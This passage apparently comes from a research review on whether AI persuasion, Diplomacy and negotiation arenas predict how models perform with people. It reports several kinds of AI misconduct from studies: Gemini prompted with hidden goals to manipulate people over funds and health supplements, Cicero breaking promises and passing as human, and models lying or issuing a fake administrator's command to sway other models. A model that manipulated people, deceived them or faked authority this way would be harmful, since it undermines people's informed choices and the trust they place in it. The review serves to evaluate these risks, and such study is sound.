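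Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work suggesting that some AI systems could match or surpass online workers at persuasion. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI-written and human-written messages and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), Havin and Kleinman had Hebrew speakers discuss policy questions on Telegram. People changed their answers to 19.2% of questions after chatting with a GPT-4 bot and 23.6% after chatting with another person, not a significant difference. A second model shortened the bot's messages and matched them to the user's style, which may have removed the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues later found. But the study was also small and used an older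 model, and participants knew when they were talking to a bot.

An arena's results therefore depend partly on its limits on time and message length. A model that can pack dozens of claims into a few instant messages may do very well in an unrestricted text arena and in real chat applications. Its advantage could shrink or vanish on the telephone or in a meeting, where everyone is limited to the speed of speech, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

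### Selection in one contest, performance in another

The human persuaders provide a rough test of whether winning a contest predicts later success. The researchers chose the selected laypeople through a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade a separate group of people. They invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment, where those who came did 2.5 points better than random laypeople (7.2 against 4.7). This is the easiest kind of prediction, because the task, the platform and the type of persuadee all stayed the same.

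Practice and stronger incentives, rather than talent, may explain part of the improvement. The selected laypeople had practised in about 13 tournament conversations. They also earned twice the hourly pay of random laypeople, could win up to £1,000, and received a bonus of about £8 per conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI. The only bonus available to random laypeople was £10 for finishing in the top tenth.

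The share of the gap that talent could explain depends on how much ordinary persuaders differ. The best tenth of a normally distributed group averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Pooling their groups, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 points between persuaders in the same group. At that spread, perfect selection would add about 1.2 points, half of the observed gap. But their results for the selected laypeople alone imply a spread of about 2 points, in which case selection could explain the whole gap. The tournament also selected imprecisely, since competitors averaged about eight conversations each.

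The debaters had succeeded in contests where they argued before judges, but in this experiment they chatted with strangers. They did 3.6 points better than random laypeople, so debating skill may carry over to persuasion by text. However, they also had three weeks to prepare, paid research time, practice conversations and large bonuses, and they voted on which policy positions everyone would argue. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of debating skill from the effects of preparation and money. Their lead over the selected laypeople was only 1.1 points, and the two intervals overlap heavily.

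The coaching result suggests that further preparation adds little for people who have already prepared, but it doesn't show how much the debaters gained from their first eight hours of research. A cleaner experiment would recruit debaters and laypeople, offer everyone the same pay, and randomly choose half of each group to receive the notice, research time and practice. The unprepared debaters' lead over the unprepared laypeople would then show how much a debating record predicts.

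The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received by far the highest hourly pay, but they did about as well as the tournament's best laypeople. Canvassing experience may help little in a typed discussion of policy, or the canvassers may have needed paid research time as well as a week's notice. If their experience makes them effective at work but barely improves their results in a 14-minute chat, the chat doesn't measure some of what makes a good canvasser, and even an arena that perfectly predicted the chat results would be a weak guide to canvassing.

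### Changing opinions and collecting signatures

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions because they are easy to record, but campaigns and charities usually want action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, such as one for a more proportional voting system or one against facial recognition. Participants counted as signing only if they opened a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and submitted the form.

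Talking to the AI raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how much it increased signing. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a preregistered analysis of the second experiment.

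Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe the two effects as uncorrelated, but there are too few data points to establish that. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 combinations, and from −0.60 to 0.79 with eight strategies. Noise is also a concern in the first experiment, which had only about 430 participants per combination. A moderate positive correlation is still possible, but one strong enough to choose a persuader by is less likely, particularly given the first result.

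The results for one strategy, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue, are more informative than either correlation. In the second experiment, this strategy was among the best at changing opinions, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signing raised it by 23.7 points and let the AI combine several techniques, such as asking people to plan when and how they would sign. In the first experiment, the factual prompt moved opinions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two had nearly the same effect on signing. Someone who picked a strategy by its effect on opinions could therefore end up with the one that collected the fewest signatures.

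An AI may also change opinions in one audience and prompt action in another. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who already did, who may still have needed a push to fill in the form. The researchers checked whether this pattern arose because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale, and concluded that it did not. Arenas tend to test only whether a model can change opinions. In PersuasionTrace, for example, Moore and colleagues had the persuader argue against whichever side the persuadee leaned towards, so the test did not measure how well a model mobilises supporters.

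### Donations, and the months afterwards

These findings left open whether AI's advantage over people would extend from opinions to actions, since the AI had beaten the debaters and canvassers by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, which compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, AppcoUK. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition study.

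Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The paper's headline ratio of more than three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6.

AI therefore outperformed canvassers on both opinions and donations. This is compatible with the low correlations in the petition study, because AI can beat people on both outcomes even if prompts or models rank differently on each. The researchers had also rewritten the AI's instructions to suit the new goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the version that won on opinions would have raised the most money. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is an easy decision, and larger or regular donations might be much harder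 to obtain.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, and about two-thirds of them (2,782 people) answered. Among them, the effect of talking with AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking with human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, so a buyer who expected the original lead to last would have overestimated it almost fourfold.

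Persuadees from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The follow-up was not preregistered, but the lasting effect on opinions makes it less likely that persuadees had told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The follow-up also suggests that a persuasive model's long-run influence may depend on how often people talk to it, which an experiment with a single conversation can't measure.

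### Manipulative tactics and their effects

A model may change someone's mind with good evidence or by frightening them, and an opinion scale does not distinguish between the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates how often a model tries to manipulate (propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or actions (efficacy). It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and the company included earlier results from this method in the model's official documentation.

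Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining participants read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI. The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the promoted side switched to it, calculated from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

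| Topic | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was told to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it was not. But the share of people who switched sides was 49% with those instructions and 46% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

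The instructions to manipulate made a clear difference in health, where 55% of people switched with them and 41% without. In finance, the instructions led more people to move further in the direction they already favoured. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether more frequent manipulation caused either result. They conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well those tactics work.

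Individual tactics also gave mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which tactics work. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly reports that, in 1,035 conversations between people and AI, detecting manipulative tactics did not reveal how far people's beliefs had shifted.

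The effects on actions again differed from the effects on beliefs. On public policy, people who talked to Gemini were more likely to sign a petition than people who read cards, but not significantly more likely to donate to a related organisation. In finance, the conversations roughly tripled the odds of switching funds but did not significantly affect whether people asked to see a financial adviser. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an arena that predicted persuasion in one country might not predict it in another.

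Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to language models playing the participants. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was not. Both rates were more than twice those with people, so the simulations would have greatly overestimated how often Gemini manipulated its human participants. The researchers think the simulated participants' behaviour probably explains the increase. An appendix mentions another possible reason, that they could prompt Gemini more aggressively when no person would read its replies.

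The counts are approximate. The model that detected the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set. Human experts also agreed poorly with it on such cases. Small differences in propensity are therefore hard to interpret, though a difference as large as that between 30.3% and 8.8% probably reflects a real change in behaviour.

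### Ranking several models on people

Validating a persuasion arena also requires a ranking of models by how well they persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ranks four models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which were nearly tied, and then Grok 4. The order was mostly the same for immigration and the minimum wage, which is encouraging because an arena can predict a ranking only if it is reasonably stable. But an arena could easily match the order of four models by chance, even perfectly. The six models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, of which Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the strongest, would be a slightly better basis for comparison.

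A general benchmark might predict such rankings as well as an arena. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises tests on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were generally more persuasive. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment in which the amount of factual content in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size. Prompts can change factual content considerably, so a benchmark score that doesn't reflect the prompt may miss much of what makes a deployed model persuasive.

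Language models can also judge persuasion by predicting how much a person's belief will change, without playing the person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, such predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, but they were systematically wrong about the size of the changes. They might still help to rank persuaders if the errors average out over many conversations, but not if the judge favours a particular style, as PersuasionTrace's simpler simulators favoured bare repetition.

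As in bargaining, telling apart models that perform similarly takes large samples. The intervals Hackenburg and colleagues report suggest that the results of individual conversations have a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference between two models takes about 400 conversations with each, and a 2-point difference takes about 1,600. If a 2-point difference faded over ten months as much as the gap between AI and people did, about half a point would remain. Detecting that would take some 25,000 conversations with each model, more than Hackenburg and colleagues collected in all four experiments.

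## Diplomacy played against people

The persuasion experiments measured one conversation at a time. In the board game Diplomacy, players hold many conversations over several hours, and a conversation helps them only if it changes what someone does next. Researchers have tested the same Diplomacy agents against other programs and against people, which directly tests whether arena results carry over to play against people.

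### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all write orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Every unit is equally strong, so a player usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to someone else, to push an opponent out of a province. England might promise to support Germany's move into Sweden and then order something different. No rule enforces such promises, but players need them because, according to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help.

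Most games end without an outright winner. A common scoring system then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, a share of

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each. In a variant called no-press, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

### Self-play with two players and with seven

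Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) introduced neural networks to the game in *No Press Diplomacy*, training an agent to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained their agent, DORA, entirely by self-play.

DORA first played a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. In 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, it scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. A program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of games against it by exploiting weaknesses that these players hadn't found, much as the adversaries beat KataGo.

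The same method gave very different results in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, an older program, plans one turn ahead using models of human play. The "human-start" agent used DORA's learning method but began from a model of human play.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
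| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |

When DORA and SearchBot played each other, the outnumbered agent did worse. Scores add up to 100%, so six DORAs averaged 16.5% each against one SearchBot's 1.1%, while six SearchBots averaged 14.8% each against one DORA's 11.0%. An arena could therefore rank either one higher, depending on which had more copies in the pool.

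Even two DORA agents from separate training runs couldn't work together. A support order is useless unless it matches the exact move it is meant to help, so two players who expect different plans both waste their turn. Each training run had settled on its own conventions, as with the self-play cooks that collided with their human partners. Every opponent in the table is a program, so the results only suggest that DORA would struggle with people.

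### Search anchored to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested this with people, along with a remedy. Their new agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but its planning penalised strategies that strayed too far from human play. Each player in the agent's calculations maximises

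$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, a probability for each possible set of orders, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other six players' strategies, and $u_i$ is the expected score. The anchor $\tau_i$ is a neural network's imitation of how people play. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the strategy matches the anchor and grows as the strategy puts more probability on orders that people rarely give. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

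If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy gives each set of orders $a$ a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose option A half the time and option B 1% of the time. The player becomes more likely to choose B than A only if B's expected score beats A's by more than $\lambda \ln 50$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that margin is 39 percentage points, so the player will nearly always do what people do. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, it is 0.04 percentage points, so the player will take almost any improvement.

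Diplodocus modeled each player's $\lambda$ as falling anywhere in this range. After the first turn, it chose its own orders using the lowest $\lambda$ in the range. It could therefore account for the other players' human habits without having to copy them.

The researchers then ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents. Two agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different penalties. The third, BRBot, had learned the best response to opponents who play exactly like the imitation network, and the fourth was a retrained DORA. The researchers also scored the same agents in a pool of programs, so the study is a small test of whether results against programs predict results against people.

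| Agent | Average score among programs | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

The agents rank in the same order in games among programs and in games with people, except that the two Diplodocus versions, which were practically tied, swap places. The rank correlation is 0.8, but with only four agents, chance would produce one at least that high 17% of the time. The scores themselves are harder to compare. Diplodocus led BRBot by 10 or 11 points among programs and by 3 or 4 with people, but each score from the games with people has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the lead may not really have shrunk.

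The composition of the pool probably explains much of this agreement. All eight of its regular members relied on models of human play, so playing against them resembled playing against people. DORA's 13% with people is also close to the 11% that the original DORA scored against six SearchBots. DORA would probably have ranked first if the pool had consisted of DORAs.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of the tournament games without knowing which agent had played. They made similar criticisms of DORA, saying it tended to attack several neighbours at once and misjudged how people would react. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Each expert had seen a different set of only seven games per agent, which suggests that a handful of matches is too few to judge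 a negotiator.

### How Cicero joined planning to talk

Players can't talk to each other in no-press Diplomacy, and their conversations are the reason to use the game as a test of negotiation. Later in 2022, many of the same researchers at Meta built Cicero, an agent that plays with conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planner like Diplodocus's with a fairly small language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games.

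The planner first predicts what each player will do, using the board, the conversations so far and the anchor to human play. It then chooses Cicero's own orders. If $a_i$ is a possible set of orders and $\pi_{-i}$ the prediction for everyone else, it picks the $a_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.003 and the anchor $\tau_i$ now takes account of what Cicero has said. The second term therefore favours orders consistent with its messages.

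For each conversation, the planner passes the language model an "intent". This contains the orders Cicero plans to give and the orders it will try to get the other player to give, chosen from those the other player is likely to accept. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would reveal too much to an enemy. Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it submits the orders from its latest plan.

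This design makes Cicero mostly honest about the current turn, because its messages are based on what it plans to do at that moment. It can still break a promise if its plan changes later. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero also did not consider how a message would affect another player's trust over the rest of the game.

### What the 40 games showed

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, each against six people. It faced 82 different opponents and had an average score of 25.8%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

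Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that Cicero's average score was more than double the human average of 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because scores add up to 100% and anything Cicero gains lowers its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get, which is still a clear success. If its scores varied from game to game as much as Diplodocus's did, with a standard deviation of about 28 points, a 95% interval for its average would run from roughly 17% to 35%.

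But the result doesn't show how much the conversations contributed. Diplodocus had averaged 26% and 27% against people without sending any messages. It faced different opponents, though, and Cicero's could negotiate with each other, so a silent agent might have done worse against them. A direct test would enter two versions of Cicero in the same league, one of them unable to send messages. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the test would need about 125 games with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop.

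### Tactics or communication

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used two other methods to test what Cicero's messages contributed. In the first, Cicero played all seven seats in 180 games. Only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could use full English, send only messages about specific moves, or send random messages from old human games.

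The content of the messages made no detectable difference. The best type of message gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France, the easiest power, gained 2.8 centres over playing Russia. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy, but these games are weak evidence about people because no people played in them. Copies of one planner already predict each other well, so messages are less useful to them than to a person, who may decide whom to attack based on who has been friendly.

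The second approach was 24 games, each with two to four human players and Ciceros in the remaining seats. A Cicero won 20 of them. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. Its lead is therefore real but smaller than it appears from the 20 wins alone.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned orders before each round of talks. Cicero's plans were already on record. If Germany planned to move to the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany then moved to Sweden, the researchers counted that as persuasion by England. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move in a message but did not order it. A program extracted the proposed moves from the messages. Of the cases it flagged, 81% were correct for persuasion, but only about half were correct for broken commitments.

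| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero and people both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. This is the best evidence that Cicero's communication was weaker than its tactics. But the measure counts agreement as persuasion only if the move was not in the other player's original plan, and Cicero tends to suggest moves that the other player is already likely to make. The measure also ignores whether the new move helped the persuader. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people about 107, which may have made up for some of Cicero's lower success rate.

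The figures on broken commitments reflect Cicero's design more than its ability. Its builders aimed for a low rate of deception, and its planner bases messages on its real intentions, so the figures do not show whether an agent trained to deceive could do so. The measure also misses deception that involves no specific move, such as a false promise of an alliance.

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. Human players reported telling each other 45 lies, of which the recipients caught five.

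### What the opponents knew

The three experiments differed in what human players knew about their AI opponents. In the Diplodocus tournament, players knew that each game contained one AI but not which player it was. Cicero's 82 opponents were not told that they were playing an AI. In the 2024 games, players knew that bots were present and guessed during play which opponents were bots.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for the secrecy. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known AI differently. Several players in an earlier no-press experiment said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. Six Diplomacy players who agree on a target can eliminate almost anyone, so being recognised could do far more harm than in the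 bargaining experiment, where players labelled as AI lost 18%.

Cicero's league opponents sent no in-game messages suggesting that they suspected an AI. Time pressure may have helped, since players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn. Bakhtin and colleagues think this made Cicero's occasional contradictions look like ordinary human mistakes. They expect longer negotiations, which tend to be more detailed, to be harder for Cicero. It still usually won in the 2024 games, which allowed ten minutes, but that is also a short time to negotiate with six people.

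Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people who know bots may be present can reliably identify Cicero. They base this on an F-score, which combines the share of bots that players found with the share of their accusations that were right. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so if the F-score measures success at finding bots, a player who labelled every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.80.

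However, people marked more of their messages to Cicero as lies (273) than of their messages to other people (45). Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both figures by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each by the number of messages sent to that type of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still large difference. Cicero's lower success at persuasion may therefore be partly due to people distrusting a suspected bot, rather than to what it wrote.

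None of these experiments put one openly identified AI in a game with six people. The 2024 games came closest, but each included three to five Ciceros, so people could not unite against a single bot. Cicero's league score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well it plays when people think it is human. An AI that has to disclose that it is one could do much worse.

### Arenas for general-purpose language models

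Cicero and Diplodocus were built to play Diplomacy, but by 2025 researchers were also testing general-purpose models that had no special training for the game. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish even a minimal version. Its human comparison score comes from a single-player setting, which doesn't test negotiation with people.

Later that year, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, got much smaller models to complete whole games, largely by describing the board better. Their description lists each unit's nearby enemies, the closest unclaimed supply centres and all legal moves. A model can therefore fail in such an arena because the board was poorly described to it.

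In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the tested model always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, play the other powers. Each model plays 20 games with full negotiation. Larger models generally did better, and the scores correlated with LMArena's Chatbot Arena ratings at 0.65. If that figure covers all 13 benchmarked models, its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.88. Duffy and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. It shows some agreement with a general measure of quality, but it can't show that the models would rank the same against human players.

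There are reasons to doubt that they would. The DORA results showed that a seven-player ranking can depend on who fills the other seats, and here one model fills all six. A ranking under one prompt may also not hold under another. When Devstral-Small itself played France, a more aggressive prompt raised its wins from three games in ten to nine in ten.

Negotiation may also change which models stand out. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were the two strongest models in the benchmark. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. With 20 games per model, the lead could also have shrunk by luck.

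A separate persuasion test shows how misleading results can be when the counterpart is a model. The tested model played Turkey, which all the other powers regarded as an enemy, and had one round of messages to improve those relationships. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lying and apologising worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey, succeeded about as often as the best of the other strategies and improved relationships by more than twice as much. A human player probably wouldn't take such a command seriously. An arena that counted these results would reward skill at exploiting language models, which may be a real security problem but is little evidence of skill at diplomacy with people.

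A validation study would follow the design of the Diplodocus tournament. It would seat each of several language models with six people, then compare the models' scores in those games with their scores on the benchmark.

### Beyond the board

In Diplomacy, results against other programs carried over to games against people for agents that had learned from human play. For agents trained purely by self-play, they carried over in the two-player game but not in the seven-player one. This evidence comes from a few specialised agents in fast games between strangers.

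None of these experiments measured the same agent in Diplomacy and in another kind of negotiation. Such a comparison is barely possible for Cicero. Its intents are lists of orders to armies and fleets, and its planner assigns value to supply centres, so it can't negotiate a salary or a supply contract without being rebuilt. Brown and colleagues similarly note that Cicero could manipulate people only about plans in a board game. They warn that the same technique for steering conversation could be used to defraud people, but the 40 games did not test that.

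General-purpose models don't have this limitation. The same model can play Diplomacy and bargain over a job offer, so researchers could test several models in both settings and compare the rankings. Even a close match would need careful interpretation, because Diplomacy players expect betrayal and accept it as part of the game, while a customer who learns that a supplier's agent lied may cancel the contract.

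## Deal value, relationships and reputation

Most negotiation arenas stop scoring when the two sides agree or give up, so a contract cancelled later wouldn't affect the score. Game Arena records who got more, and PieArena records how the two sides divided the surplus. But a company may also want its suppliers to deal with it again. An arena score could then be repeatable, and even carry over to negotiations with people, but still rank agents by the wrong outcome.

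### What negotiators value

Psychologists use the term "subjective value" for a negotiation's psychological effects on the people involved, as distinct from the terms of the deal. To measure it, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, first asked 103 people (students, members of the public and professional negotiators) to list what had mattered to them in two recent negotiations, one personal and one in business. The terms of the deal came up most often, but half of the participants didn't list them. Those who did rated them no more important than the other things they listed.

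The answers fell into 20 categories. Fifteen negotiation experts sorted examples from each category into piles, and a statistical analysis of the piles produced four groups:

- feelings about the outcome, such as believing that the terms were good
- feelings about the self, such as having saved face or done the right thing
- feelings about the process, such as having been listened to
- feelings about the relationship, such as trusting the other side

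Curhan and colleagues then wrote a long list of questions, tried them on 141 business students and kept the best four for each group. Answers from another 272 students fitted the same four-part structure. The resulting questionnaire is the *Subjective Value Inventory* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2005). It begins by asking how satisfied people are with their own outcome. People are asked to answer even if the talks failed, so it also covers negotiations that produced no surplus to divide.

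To see whether these feelings merely reflect how good a deal someone got, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate a sale of recycling equipment. Students who scored more points felt better about the outcome, but not significantly better about themselves, the process or the relationship. With 104 students, the study could have missed correlations below about 0.2. Near the end of the course, the students rated their earlier counterparts as possible teammates for a graded exercise. Those with higher subjective value from the negotiation were more willing to work with that counterpart again, while their own points made no detectable difference.

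Arenas record results like the points in this exercise, but those points did not predict whom people wanted to work with. *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes more recent research in which women got the same financial results as men, and so would score the same in an arena that measured only surplus, but left their counterparts more satisfied and more eager to deal with them again.

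### A year after the job offer

For *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) surveyed people who had negotiated job offers and followed up a year later. Higher subjective value from the negotiation predicted greater satisfaction with the job and the pay, and less intention to leave. The economic value of the deal had no apparent effect on any of these, including satisfaction with pay.

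This result matters to anyone planning to let an AI negotiate salaries, but the study was a survey, so it can't show that the negotiation caused the later attitudes. An employer that treats candidates well probably treats employees well too, so a pleasant negotiation may be a sign of a good job rather than a reason for liking it. Generally contented people may also give favourable answers both times. And the study measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they left.

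Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate twice. Those with higher subjective value (better feelings about the negotiation) after the first round got better individual and joint results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for economic results in the first. So good feelings can improve later results, at least in a two-round exercise.

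In all these studies, people's own feelings predicted their later attitudes or results. Arena designers who want to forecast whether counterparts will deal with an agent again therefore have to ask the counterparts how they feel, since the agent's own satisfaction would be a weak predictor.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a large arena competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The 254 agents in the preliminary round bargained over a used table, and the 197 in the final round bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In each scenario, every agent negotiated twice with every other, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the competition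 ranked sets of instructions rather than models.

The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the counterpart's subjective value, and the number of messages the negotiation took. In the chair and table exercises, an agent that failed to agree claimed nothing. In the other two exercises, it got 500 out of a possible 3,500 points.

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and for dominance (being firm and pushing one's own interests). Vaccaro and colleagues compared these ratings with the negotiation results. The table shows the statistically significant relationships they describe, first for all negotiations, then for only those that ended in a deal.

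| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | – |
| Value claimed, price exercises | More | More |
| Points earned, multi-issue exercises | More | – |
| Value created | More | – |
| Counterpart's subjective value | Higher | – |
| Points earned when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
| Value claimed when there was a deal | – | More |

In the multi-issue exercises, warm agents got worse terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals often enough to finish ahead. By contrast, MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose creator told it that only winning mattered, struggled to claim value because other agents walked away so often.

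The advantage of warmth therefore depends on what an agent gets when it fails to reach a deal. In an invented example, a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its multi-issue negotiations and averages 1,800 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in 75% and averages 2,000. If each failure is worth 500 points, the warm agent averages 1,670 points per negotiation and the cold one 1,625. If each failure were worth more than 800 points and nothing else changed, the cold agent would rank higher. As Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan, who also worked on the competition, expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

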